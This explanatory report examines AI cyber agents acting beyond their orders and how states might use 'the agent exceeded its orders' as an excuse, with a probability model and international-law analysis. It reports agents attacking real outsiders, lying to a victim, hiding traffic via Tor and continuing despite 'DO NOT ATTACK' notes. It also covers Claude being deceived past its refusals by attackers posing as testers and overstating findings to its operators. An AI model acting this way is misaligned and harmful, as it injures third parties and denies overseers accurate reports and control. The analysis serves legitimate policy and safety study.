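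The agent had therefore denied the attack before its operator knew there was one. Investigators normally treat false names, a cover-up and a lie to the victim as signs of intent, but nobody had told this agent to deceive anyone. If a state's agent did this to a rival's ministry, the state's foreign minister would have to contradict the agent's earlier written denial to give an honest account. The minister would then have to argue that both the attack and the lie were unauthorized.

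AISI found out on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI contained the activity within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI then scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for behavior it might have missed.

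### What the agent understood

AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's analysis up to then had produced mixed results.

AISI researchers published a longer study in the autumn, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They added facts to the agent's working notes that made it increasingly obvious that the maintainer was a real outsider, then resumed the attack in a simulation. With 16 such additions, including a statement that the maintainer was not an authorized target, the agent usually said when questioned that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued attacking in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

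They concluded that Mythos 5 was probably using "motivated reasoning", settling on whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They could not verify this because their evidence came largely from the model's own reasoning and answers. Even with complete transcripts and months of work, the operator could not say for certain whether its agent had known the victim was real.

This uncertainty matters less for assigning blame, since what the agent believed doesn't affect whether AISI's staff ordered or tolerated the attack. It matters more for judging whether the attack could happen again. If the agent mistook a stranger for part of the test, clearer labels would fix much of the problem, but they would do little if the agent read them and continued anyway.

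### What a secret operation would leave out

AISI disclosed much more than a cyber command could. It told GitHub about the malicious activity before publishing, helped notify the users involved, and released its account a week after discovering the attack. The later study included the agent's basic instructions word for word and an edited copy of its working notes. This table pairs some of AISI's disclosures with a cyber command's likely reasons for withholding similar information.

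| AISI disclosed | It helps a victim judge | A cyber command's reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The models used, and that their filters were off | Whose agent it was, and how the operator had prepared it | It would identify the command's tools and suppliers |
| The agent's instructions and working notes | What the orders were | They would name targets and methods |
| All 19 actions, including failures | Whether the act departed from the orders | The rival could look for other intrusions |
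| The alert that exposed the activity | Whether anyone was watching | It would show gaps in the command's own monitoring |
| Full transcripts, to a few Anthropic researchers | Whether the published account is accurate | Few outsiders would have both sides' trust |

AISI also withheld names, addresses and the details of its test networks. It declined interview requests from Scientific American, which also reports that the UK government made no staff available. A few redactions like these do little damage to a disclosure, but a cyber command that redacted the targets and methods would be removing the facts in dispute.

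AISI also had unusually good reasons to be open. Its job is to find and report dangerous behavior in AI models, so an embarrassing incident was also a research finding. Nobody suspected the British government of wanting to put malware into this project. If the maintainer had worked for a rival's defense ministry, the fake identities, targeted emails and use of Tor would all have pointed to an intelligence service, and the statement that it was only a test would have sounded like a cover story.

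### Forbidden, unmentioned and unforeseen acts

"The agent exceeded its instructions" is a fair description when the agent did something its instructions ruled out, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. AISI's agent had a few prohibitions too. Its notes listed as out of scope two parts of the test network and one server marked "DO NOT TOUCH". The description would have been fair if the agent had attacked that server.

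The maintainer wasn't on that list. AISI has acknowledged that it did not tell the agents to avoid using the open internet against people or to avoid social engineering, meaning tricking people into helping. It said it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. It did tell the agent to keep trying different methods if the first one failed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended limits. AISI's word for these cases, "unsanctioned", is accurate because nobody had approved the attack. "Exceeded its instructions" describes them poorly because it suggests that the agent crossed a clear line, when nobody had prohibited the attack.

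The lack of an explicit ban did not make the maintainer a permitted target, since no list could name every stranger on the internet. A human tester with the same brief would have known to leave the maintainer alone. Mythos 5 showed some grasp of the rule against attacking outsiders but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the model sometimes argued that no responsible organizer would let it attack an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

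This appeal to common sense is weaker for a military agent. An order to get into a ministry's network may not mention the company that supplies the ministry's software, but attacking a supplier is a well-known way to gain access, so an officer might reasonably think the order covered it. If the government later called the attack on the supplier unauthorized, the victim would want to know how the command's human hackers interpreted similar orders.

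Whether an act was unforeseen is a separate question, because it depends on what the operator expected. An operator can expect its agent to break a rule and can be surprised by something its orders allowed. AISI wrote that the behavior was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated, but a week before discovering the attack, it had published a study that found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, so the surprise was probably genuine, but AISI had reason to suspect that its agents would not complete tasks in the intended way. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. AISI conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

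Any government that launches such an agent now will find it harder to claim surprise. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated challenges, each with a specified target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5 in 1%. The low figures warrant some caution because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that the test was about their conduct. But an operator can run similar tests on its own agent before using it, and a victim can ask for the results. If the command's own tests had shown the agent targeting outsiders in more than half of its runs, the attack may still have broken the agent's orders, but the officials who launched the agent had accepted that such an attack was likely.

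## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, and what autonomy adds to deniability

In the accidents of 2026, the operators admitted that the agents were theirs and explained that nobody had wanted the attacks. In September 2025, by contrast, Anthropic found people deliberately using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Of the incidents described so far, this one is the closest to what a cyber command does, but nobody has claimed that the agents exceeded their orders. The campaign is still good evidence of how people divide the work with an agent in a real operation, and of how a government responds when accused of running one.

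### What people decided and what the agents did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm only "a handful of successful intrusions". The attackers connected groups of Claude agents to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on their own, at times carrying out several operations per second.

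People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final selection of data to take. These approvals were quick. In one example, an agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an exploit and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

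The figure of 80 to 90% therefore measures the agent's share of the work and is weak evidence of who was responsible. If the state behind such a campaign said that its agent had broken in without authorization, the approvals would contradict it. The claim would be more believable about anything the agent did between approvals. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent logged in with stolen credentials, copied password data, created a hidden account to get back in, and downloaded the results before a person reviewed its work. An official might truthfully say that nobody had approved the hidden account before the agent created it. A planner can create that excuse by placing the last human approval well before the step that does the damage.

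Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. A government that relied on its agent's reports could sincerely give a rival a false account of what had happened. Anthropic also saw signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams after the first intrusions. A state that did this could hardly claim that it had never wanted the intrusion.

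### False orders in a genuine log

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the attackers lied to it. They said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

An agent's instructions are good evidence of intent only if the people who wrote them had no reason to mislead the agent. A complete and unaltered activity log from this campaign would contain orders for a defensive security test. A government could give that log to a victim as proof that a test had gone wrong, and a short extract would look even more innocent.

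On the other hand, the attackers used a commercial model, so Anthropic also had a record of what they told the agents and could examine it. Anthropic had neither launched the agents nor suffered the attack. The Hugging Face case had no such third party, because OpenAI had both developed the models and launched the agents. A victim of a rival's agent should find out early whose model it ran on and whether that company kept the instructions. But Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, not any orders they received from superiors. A state that runs a model on its own machines leaves no copy of its instructions with a foreign company, and this episode gives a careful intelligence service an obvious reason to do that.

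### China's answer

On November 14, 2025, a Bloomberg reporter asked Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, about the accusation. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, Lin replied, "I'm not familiar with the specifics you mentioned." Lin called the accusation groundless, said that China opposes hacking, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Most listeners would take this as a denial, although Lin never explicitly said that China was not involved. Lin also did not blame an AI agent. Doing so would have conceded that the attackers worked for China.

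Outside experts questioned both the attribution and the degree of automation. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that the company did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name the organizations they had targeted. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) is more cautious than Anthropic and calls the campaign "likely" Chinese state-sponsored. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute questioned the degree of automation, saying that key elements of the attack still depended on people.

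A state that denies any involvement benefits from doubts about attribution. If it instead admitted that the agents were its own and blamed them, doubts about how automated the attack was would weaken its case, because somebody could have stopped the attack at every step that needed a person.

Lin gave a similar answer in August 2026, after the US Justice Department seized web domains belonging to two platforms that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the evidence and complained that Washington had never responded to China's own accusations, including that the National Security Agency had attacked its National Time Service Center. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed attacks by runaway agents, so blaming an agent had become a more believable excuse,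 but it was of no use to the Chinese government because it did not admit any involvement.

### Taiwan's report of August 2026

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced on August 13, 2026, that hackers had attacked government agencies in July, working partly by hand and partly with AI agents such as the open-source OpenClaw. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the ministry found clear signs of an overseas source but did not mention China. The ministry's cybersecurity institute had been sending alerts since July 20. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the announcement followed a Financial Times story.

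Most of the detail comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that said it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace". Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports Dream's figures that up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days. Internal documents linked to the attack were in simplified Chinese, which experts thought pointed to somebody in China, inside or outside government. Neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm the origin, and Dream declined to show Reuters its data.

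A recovered workspace could be very valuable to a victim, because it may hold instructions that normally stay with the operator. But even a full set of instructions would not show whether the person who typed them worked for a government. In this case, no one claimed that an AI agent had acted without authorization, and no government needed to, because Taiwan had not accused one.

Experts disagreed about how much the agents had done alone. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. But the ministry's own description included manual work, and Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters, "There's still a human in there somewhere." Thomas said somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. When experts call an attack fully autonomous before anyone has established what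 people decided, they make it easier for a guilty government to blame the machine.

### Denials that nobody believes

The US government put plausible deniability into writing in 1948, when a National Security Council directive required officials to plan covert operations so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that states have often failed to meet that standard. The US role in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 was obvious, and the Kremlin's early denials of its 2014 intervention in Ukraine were unconvincing. The paper separates whether others can tell who was behind an operation from whether the state admits it, which the usual definition treats as one question. Many supposedly successful covert operations were obvious but unacknowledged.

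A denial that nobody believes can still be useful because it lets leaders show resolve to a rival while avoiding accountability at home. It can also prevent escalation. Cormac and Aldrich cite the political scientist Austin Carson, who recognized this effect of half-secret violence in his research on covert intervention in the Korean War. The injured state's leaders may know who attacked them, but they face less public pressure to hit back as long as nobody officially names the attacker.

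Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, found that states accused of cyber operations typically refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", which sounds like a denial but leaves open the possibility that they did it. They argue that a state can gain by remaining a suspect, because its rivals may credit it with more skill and determination, and it avoids the risk of escalation that an open admission would bring. Lin's answer in 2025 is a borderline example, since "groundless" is close to a flat denial but Lin avoided the facts of the case.

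A public unauthorized-action claim would end this ambiguity. The victim's leaders could no longer act as if they didn't know who was responsible, and they would have to say whether they accepted the explanation. A private claim preserves more of the old arrangement, because both governments know what happened but neither has to discuss it in public. Governments that want to avoid a crisis therefore have good reason to make such claims privately.

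### Gangs, rogue officers and faulty machines

States could already blame others for their operations, and an agent differs from each of the usual culprits.

A proxy group gives the state some distance because its members have their own motives. A gang may attack a hospital for the ransom, whatever its protectors want. But its members are also a liability, because people facing prison may tell investigators who hired them. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the 'New Threat' Environment*, from a British defense think tank, describes a murder-for-hire plot that Iran's intelligence ministry developed against a dissident. In January 2024, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiracy in that case. Investigators cannot arrest an AI agent, and if its operators lied to it, as the attackers lied to Claude, even its sincere answers would mislead them. But an agent has no use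 for a ransom and somebody gave it its goal, so a state that admits launching it cannot claim that the agent acted for its own profit.

Blaming a rogue officer is a closer comparison to blaming an AI agent. Cormac and Aldrich note that some scholars see plausible deniability as a domestic arrangement, in which senior officials deny personal knowledge of an operation and punish "rogue elephants" when it is exposed. Similarly, a state that blames an agent admits the operation happened but denies having decided to carry it out. Punishing an officer makes the story somewhat more credible, because the government loses an experienced person and risks that the officer will talk. The government loses very little by switching off an agent if it can start another copy the next morning.

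Investigators can restart an agent, unlike an officer, from the same point with the same instructions and count how often it repeats the act, as Anthropic and AISI did with their own test agents. Either result could embarrass an honest government. If the agent deletes the port's backups in most of the reruns, the orders on file are enough to explain the deletion without a secret one, but the command could have discovered the danger by testing. If the agent almost never repeats the deletion, the command had less reason to expect it, but the victim has more reason to wonder whether somebody told the agent to do it.

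An ordinary malfunction, such as a stuck valve or a failed guidance system, usually looks purposeless. An AI agent that goes wrong can still choose targets, steal passwords and hide its tracks in pursuit of a goal its operator never intended. The victim of a mechanical failure may also have wreckage to examine, whereas an agent's log stays with its operator.

### The excuse and its price

Before 2026, a foreign minister who blamed an AI agent for an attack would have seemed to be making a desperate excuse. A minister can now cite American companies and a British government institute whose agents attacked third parties, and Australia's acceptance that OpenAI's agent had gone beyond its instructions. These precedents help honest and lying governments equally. A lying government can also learn from the published accounts what a real accident looks like, including the warnings that staff failed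 to act on and the weeks that passed before the operator noticed.

Autonomy also lets officials leave more unsaid. A commander who gives human hackers a vague order depends on them to guess what it means and then keep quiet about it. An agent may work out for itself that destroying the backups would serve the goal, so no one has to discuss them. If investigators later obtained every order and message, they might find no record of a decision to attack the port, though the commander may have wanted and expected the attack.

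But unlike silence, the excuse requires the state to admit that the agent was its own, which may have legal consequences. Lin's answer in 2025 admitted nothing and gave the other side nothing to follow up. A minister who says that an agent exceeded its orders should expect an almost immediate demand to see those orders, and refusing will look like guilt.

By making the claim, the state also admits to every rival and ally that it launches agents it cannot control. Brown and Fazal describe states that benefit from seeming capable and determined. A state that confesses to a runaway agent may still seem capable, but it risks looking careless rather than determined. Allies who share networks or intelligence with its cyber command may want to know what else it has running. The excuse also weakens with repeated use, because a government that uses it a third time is admitting, at best, that it kept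 launching agents after two had escaped its control.

Autonomy probably adds a fallback to the older forms of denial without replacing them. A government accused of routine spying gains little by blaming an agent when it can say that it is unfamiliar with the specifics. Blaming the agent becomes more useful when the victim already has strong evidence of whose agent it was and the damage is serious enough that silence might bring retaliation. By then the state has lost most of its ability to deny ownership, so it gives up less by admitting it. An honest government would have the same reasons to speak up at that moment, so the timing of the claim doesn't help the victim judge whether it is true.

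The claim can also be useful without being believable. A victim that thinks the claim is probably false may still accept it in public because its leaders want a way out of the crisis. This is risky, because the rival might conclude that the excuse works.

### How much the claim should count as evidence

Simple arithmetic can help a victim judge how much the claim should change the probability it assigns to an accident. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has published data for estimating the real ones.

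Suppose that a state's agent damaged a rival's systems in each of 200 incidents, and that 5% were accidents. Suppose also that states always say the agent acted without authorization after an accident, and say so half the time after a deliberate attack. The 10 accidents then produce 10 true claims, and the 190 deliberate attacks produce 95 false ones. Since 10 of the 105 claims are true, a victim that hears the claim should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 5% to about 10%. If 20% of the incidents were accidents, there would be 40 true claims and 80 false ones, and the chance would rise from 20% to 33%.

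The general formula is:

chance of accident after the claim = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × d)

Here p is the share of incidents that are accidents, h is how often an honest state makes the claim, and d is how often a deliberate attacker makes it. The ratio of h to d, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the claim is after an accident than after a deliberate attack. It is 2 in both examples, so the claim doubles the odds that the incident was an accident. If those odds start at 1 to 19, they rise to 2 to 19, and a deliberate attack is still far more likely.

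This table keeps the assumption that honest states always make the claim and varies how often attackers do.

| Accidents as a share of incidents | If 10% of attackers make the claim | If 50% do | If all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 20% |

If every attacker makes the claim, it carries no information, and the victim is left with the estimate it started from.

Real accidents can change two of these numbers. As more agents escape control, accidents may become a larger share of incidents. Attackers may also notice that people now believe the excuse, and use it more. Suppose the share of accidents rises from 5% to 20%, and attackers who used to make the claim half the time now always make it. The chance that an incident was an accident, given the claim, would rise from about 10% to 20%. The victim should then be more willing to believe there was an accident,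 even though the minister's statement would no longer be evidence of one.

The share of incidents that are accidents is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it depends on which incidents the victim counts. Taiwan's National Security Bureau put Chinese cyberattacks on the island's key infrastructure at an average of 2.63 million a day in 2025, according to Blanchard and Satter. Even thousands of accidents would be a tiny share of a total like that. It would be more useful to compare accidents with cases in which agents launched by states did serious damage, but there is no public count of those cases. The accidents at AI companies can't be used for that count because they happened in tests.

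Some honest states will also keep quiet, because governments have many reasons not to discuss cyber operations, so silence doesn't prove guilt. Suppose that secrecy rules allow only 30% of honest states to make the claim, while half of attackers make it because they prepared the excuse in advance. If the victim initially put the chance of an accident at 20%, hearing the claim should lower that estimate to about 13%.

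Records can change the estimate much more than statements can. In the first example, with its 10 true claims and 95 false ones, suppose the victim asks to compare the operator's records with its own. If 9 in 10 honest governments can provide records that match, and only 1 in 10 attackers can fake them well enough, a match raises the chance of an accident from about 10% to almost 50%. Military secrecy would probably make honest governments less willing to share records. If only 3 in 10 of them could do so, a match would raise the chance to 24%. A refusal would lower it only from about 10% to about 8%, because most honest governments would refuse too.

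## State responsibility when an agent exceeds its orders

A victim may never learn whether an AI agent exceeded its orders, but it can often hold the rival state legally responsible without knowing. The main rules are in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has ruled that the central one, on state organs, reflects customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

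Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct, including a failure to act, is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Those obligations come from treaties and custom, so a victim has to identify the rule that the agent's act broke.

In the invented port case, the rival minister admitted the copying of shipping records but said the deletion of the backups was unauthorized. International law has no general ban on spying, so the copying may not have broken any rule. The deletion probably did, but lawyers could disagree about which one. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a leading guide to the law of cyber operations, disagreed about whether disabling a system without physical damage counts as an "attack" in war. The legal dispute is therefore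 likely to be about the deletion, the act the minister says was unauthorized.

### Military units and their orders

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, however junior the officials involved. After the Second World War, claims commissions applied this principle to mayors and police officers. A military cyber command is plainly a state organ. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the acts of the command's AI agents are therefore also attributable to the state, because it makes no difference who or what carried them out.

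The commentary to Article 2 requires "some action or omission by a human being or group" behind every act of a state. An AI agent is not a human being, but people at the command decided to give the agent its access and launch it, and that decision supplies the human action. The deletion would be the command's conduct whether a lawyer described the agent as a weapon the command fired or compared it to a junior officer.

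Article 7 covers the minister's excuse. An organ's conduct still counts as the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided the organ was acting in its official capacity. This holds even if the rest of the government disowns the act. Spain explained the reason for such a rule in 1898, when Italy asked for its opinion on a dispute with Peru. Without the rule, Spain wrote, the law would encourage abuse, because there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders. The port's government has the same difficulty proving what the rival secretly ordered, but under Article 7 it doesn't have to.

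In the leading case, decided in 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire. When they failed, they took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and "used means placed at their disposal". An agent that deletes backups using the command's servers, exploits and stolen passwords has similarly used means placed at its disposal.

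Article 7 does not cover purely private acts, such as an officer settling a personal quarrel off duty. A state would struggle to use this exception for an AI agent, which has no private affairs. The state may have a real defense if the agent was hijacked, because a hijacker is not acting for the command, although the victim could still ask whether the command had protected the agent properly. Otherwise, attribution depends little on whether the command's agent overreached, escaped from a test, followed a vague order or carried out a secret one.

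The same reasoning applies to AISI because it is part of the British government. Its agent's attack on the open-source project was probably the United Kingdom's conduct under Article 4, even though nobody had approved it. It is much less clear that the attack broke an obligation to another state, since the target was a private project and the attack failed.

### Rules that require intent or knowledge

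A state can usually break an international obligation without meaning to, but some breaches require a particular state of mind. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. Under a rule like that, a true claim that the agent acted without authorization could mean there was no breach, though the act would still be the state's. The International Law Commission accepts that ignored instructions may be relevant to whether there was a breach, even though they don't affect attribution.

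The accused state would argue that its officers could not have intended something they neither ordered nor expected. The victim could reply that officers can intend a result without writing it down, and could point to test results the officers had seen or to a decision to let the agent continue. So if the rule depends on state of mind, the victim needs the operator's records.

A court might also have to decide whether the agent's own knowledge counts. The commentary refers to the intention or knowledge of "State organs or agents", but it was written about people. If the agent's log shows that it knew the port was civilian, it is unsettled whether the state therefore knew. Even a court willing to consider the question would find it hard to answer, as AISI's researchers did when they studied Mythos 5.

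Individual officers have more protection than their state does. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be liable for crimes they should have known about. Malik and colleagues caution that the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal set a stricter test in the Blaškić case. The judges required information that put the commander on notice of offenses, and held that knowing about some risk, however low, was not enough. A fast agent may do the damage before any such information exists. Its commander could then escape punishment while the state still owed the victim reparation.

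### Events beyond a state's control

A government might instead plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. The standard example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into another country's airspace. Greater difficulty or expense is not enough. The tribunal in the Rainbow Warrior arbitration between New Zealand and France described the test as one of "absolute and material impossibility".

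The rival would struggle to excuse the agent's behavior under Article 23 by saying that nobody predicted it and nobody could have stopped it in time. An easily foreseeable event doesn't qualify, and after the incidents of 2026 it is hard to call an agent's overreach unforeseeable. The command could also have met its obligations by not launching the agent, or by launching it without permission to delete files. Article 23 excludes situations due to the state's own conduct, and the commentary excludes those caused by the state's neglect, even when the injury was an accident.

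In 1906, a bullet from a French warship killed an American officer on the USS Chattanooga as the ship entered the Chinese harbor of Chefoo. The United States accepted that this was an accident, but argued that the French officers running the rifle practice should have stopped firing when the ship came into the line of fire. It obtained reparation. The port's government could make the same argument about whoever should have been watching the agent.

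The rival can still plead force majeure if it contributed to the event unwittingly and in good faith, because its contribution must be substantial to rule out the plea. Article 23 also bars the plea when a state has "assumed the risk", but the International Law Commission interprets this narrowly, requiring the state to have accepted the risk unequivocally and toward the country to which it owed the obligation. Secretly launching a dangerous agent, though reckless, does not meet that test because it makes no commitment to the victim. The port's government would do better to argue that the overreach was foreseeable and resulted from the rival's own decisions.

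The plea would be strongest if an outsider had used an unknown flaw to break into a well-guarded test environment and release the agent. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether the state should compensate for the victim's material losses.

### Contractors under government control

The US memorandum of August 2026 on private cyber operations makes these questions harder. If a participating firm's agent damaged a foreign ministry, the injured state could try to attribute the damage to the United States in two ways.

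Article 5 covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison. Article 7 then applies to them as it does to an army, so the state cannot use the fact that they exceeded their orders as a defense. The injured state would argue that pursuing foreign criminals on the government's behalf is a form of policing. Washington could answer that Article 5 is narrow, and that letting a firm take part in a program does not give it public powers. The outcome would depend largely on the rules and contracts that implement the memorandum.

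Article 8 covers private parties that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the act that did the harm. The commentary excludes conduct that was only peripheral to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". A state that gives a private party lawful instructions is generally not responsible if the party carries them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it is responsible even if the party ignored particular instructions.

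Effective control is hard to prove. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed and supported the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but declined to treat everything they did as American conduct. The Yugoslavia tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed groups, but it was deciding a different legal question.

"The agent exceeded its orders" can therefore be a serious legal defense for a government that used a contractor, but it is a weak one for a government that used its own cyber command. The memorandum would help with that defense because, as Just Security reports, it prohibits operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to reach the threshold for a use of force. If an agent caused such harm, the government could say it had never authorized that harm.

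The defense gets weaker the more closely officials supervise. Just Security recommends real-time monitoring and a way for operators to shut an agent down. Both would make operations safer, but officials' use of them would also help a victim prove control under Article 8. This gives a government worried about its legal exposure some reason to avoid close supervision. It would gain less by doing so if Article 5 applied, because the victim would not have to prove control. Whatever the firm's status, the officials who approved the operation belong to a state organ, so their decisions are the state's conduct.

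### Independent AI companies

OpenAI does not appear to have been acting for the US government when its agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. States are not generally responsible for private conduct, and even a state-owned company usually counts as separate from its government. The legal question between the two countries would therefore be whether the United States had taken reasonable care to prevent or stop the harm.

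A state can be responsible for its own inaction in such cases. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because it knew or must have known of them and did not warn other states. The court also held Iran responsible for failing to take appropriate steps when militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

The Articles set no general standard of care, and there is disagreement over how much a government must do about harmful cyber activity by companies on its territory. Its officials' knowledge would probably matter most. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but a company's knowledge is not automatically attributed to its government. It is harder for a government to plead ignorance over incidents after July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that test agents could escape. If a US agency had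 learned of the Medicare intrusion in July and kept quiet until September, Australia could have compared the agency's silence to Albania's.

A state can also be responsible for some of a company's acts but not others. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. An AI company that tests its next product and also runs classified operations could be in the same position, so a victim would need to know which job the agent was doing.

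### What the injured state can demand

Once a state is responsible, it has duties whether or not the victim complains. Article 30 requires it to stop a wrongful act that is continuing, including a series of breaches that may go on. For the port, that would mean shutting down every copy of the agent that could still do harm. Article 30 also requires "appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition" if the circumstances call for them. An assurance is usually a verbal promise, while a guarantee involves something more, such as preventive measures.

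Governments have long made such demands. In 1904, Russian warships fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats, and Britain sought guarantees that it would not happen again. A few years earlier, after the British navy seized German ships during the Boer War, Germany pressed Britain to order its commanders to leave German merchant ships alone outside the war zone. The port's government could similarly ask the rival to change its agents' permissions and standing instructions.

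A state may be unable to promise that an accident will never happen again, and the law allows for this. In the LaGrand case of 2001, Germany sought assurances after the United States failed to tell German prisoners of their right to consular help. The International Court of Justice noted that a state might not be able to give a firm guarantee, and held that an American commitment to carry out specific measures met Germany's request for a general assurance. A command that doesn't understand why its agent deleted the backups could still guarantee that no agent will have permission to delete files without an officer's approval.

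Article 31 requires full reparation, which means restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the wrongful act and compensating for any remaining damage. The port could claim the cost of rebuilding its customs system, and perhaps the value of trade it lost while the system was down, but not compensation for every distant consequence. The commentary lists deliberate harm among the factors that may affect how far this liability extends, so proof that the harm was accidental could reduce the compensation owed. The port must also act reasonably to limit its losses. If it left a spare copy of the records unused for a month, it might not recover that month's losses.

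The responsible state can't use its own laws, including secrecy laws, to excuse failing to stop the act or repair the damage. But Articles 30 and 31 don't give the victim a right to see the agent's orders or activity log. The port's government most wants the information in these records. It can ask for them as part of a guarantee, but it would have to negotiate to get them.

### Limits on countermeasures

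If the rival refuses to meet these duties, the injured state may take countermeasures. These are acts, such as freezing the rival's assets, that would normally break the injured state's own obligations to the rival. The injured state may use them only to make the rival comply. They can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and they must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act. As far as possible, they should be reversible. The injured state must first demand that the rival comply, and it must offer to negotiate.

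A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If a hijacker ran the agent and the accused state was not responsible, the countermeasures could be unlawful even if the injured state sincerely believed the evidence. Retaliating with its own AI agent would be especially risky, because the injured state would have to keep that agent to proportionate acts against the right country. If the agent exceeded its orders, Article 7 would apply to the injured state as well.

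While the facts are unclear, a state can more safely respond by expelling diplomats, withdrawing voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. These acts are unfriendly but lawful, so the state doesn't need to prove a wrongful act first.

The accused state can also remove the case for countermeasures by stopping its agent and offering compensation. The International Law Commission considers it highly unlikely that countermeasures would be justified against a state that had done both but refused, say, to apologize. Admitting responsibility early could therefore help an honest government more than arguing at length about what orders it gave.

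### Technical, operational and command attribution

Malik and colleagues divide attribution into three levels. Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted. Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander that configured and activated it. Command attribution depends on whether the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

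The paper applies the framework to NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 65 countries. The United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, and the paper treats technical attribution to Russia as resolved. But no public record shows who authorized the malware to spread beyond Ukraine, so the other levels remain undocumented. Separating the levels lets a government publish what it knows about an agent's owner without claiming to know who approved the attack.

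A victim that treated the levels as a list of things to prove could be misled. Operational attribution, as the paper defines it, requires a documented record of the deployment, which a secret service is unlikely to release. The command test comes from the criminal law for individuals. Under Articles 4 and 7, the port's government does not have to meet either requirement to hold the rival state responsible for its cyber command's agent. The framework also has no separate level for whether the agent departed from its orders, which is the main point of an unauthorized-action claim.

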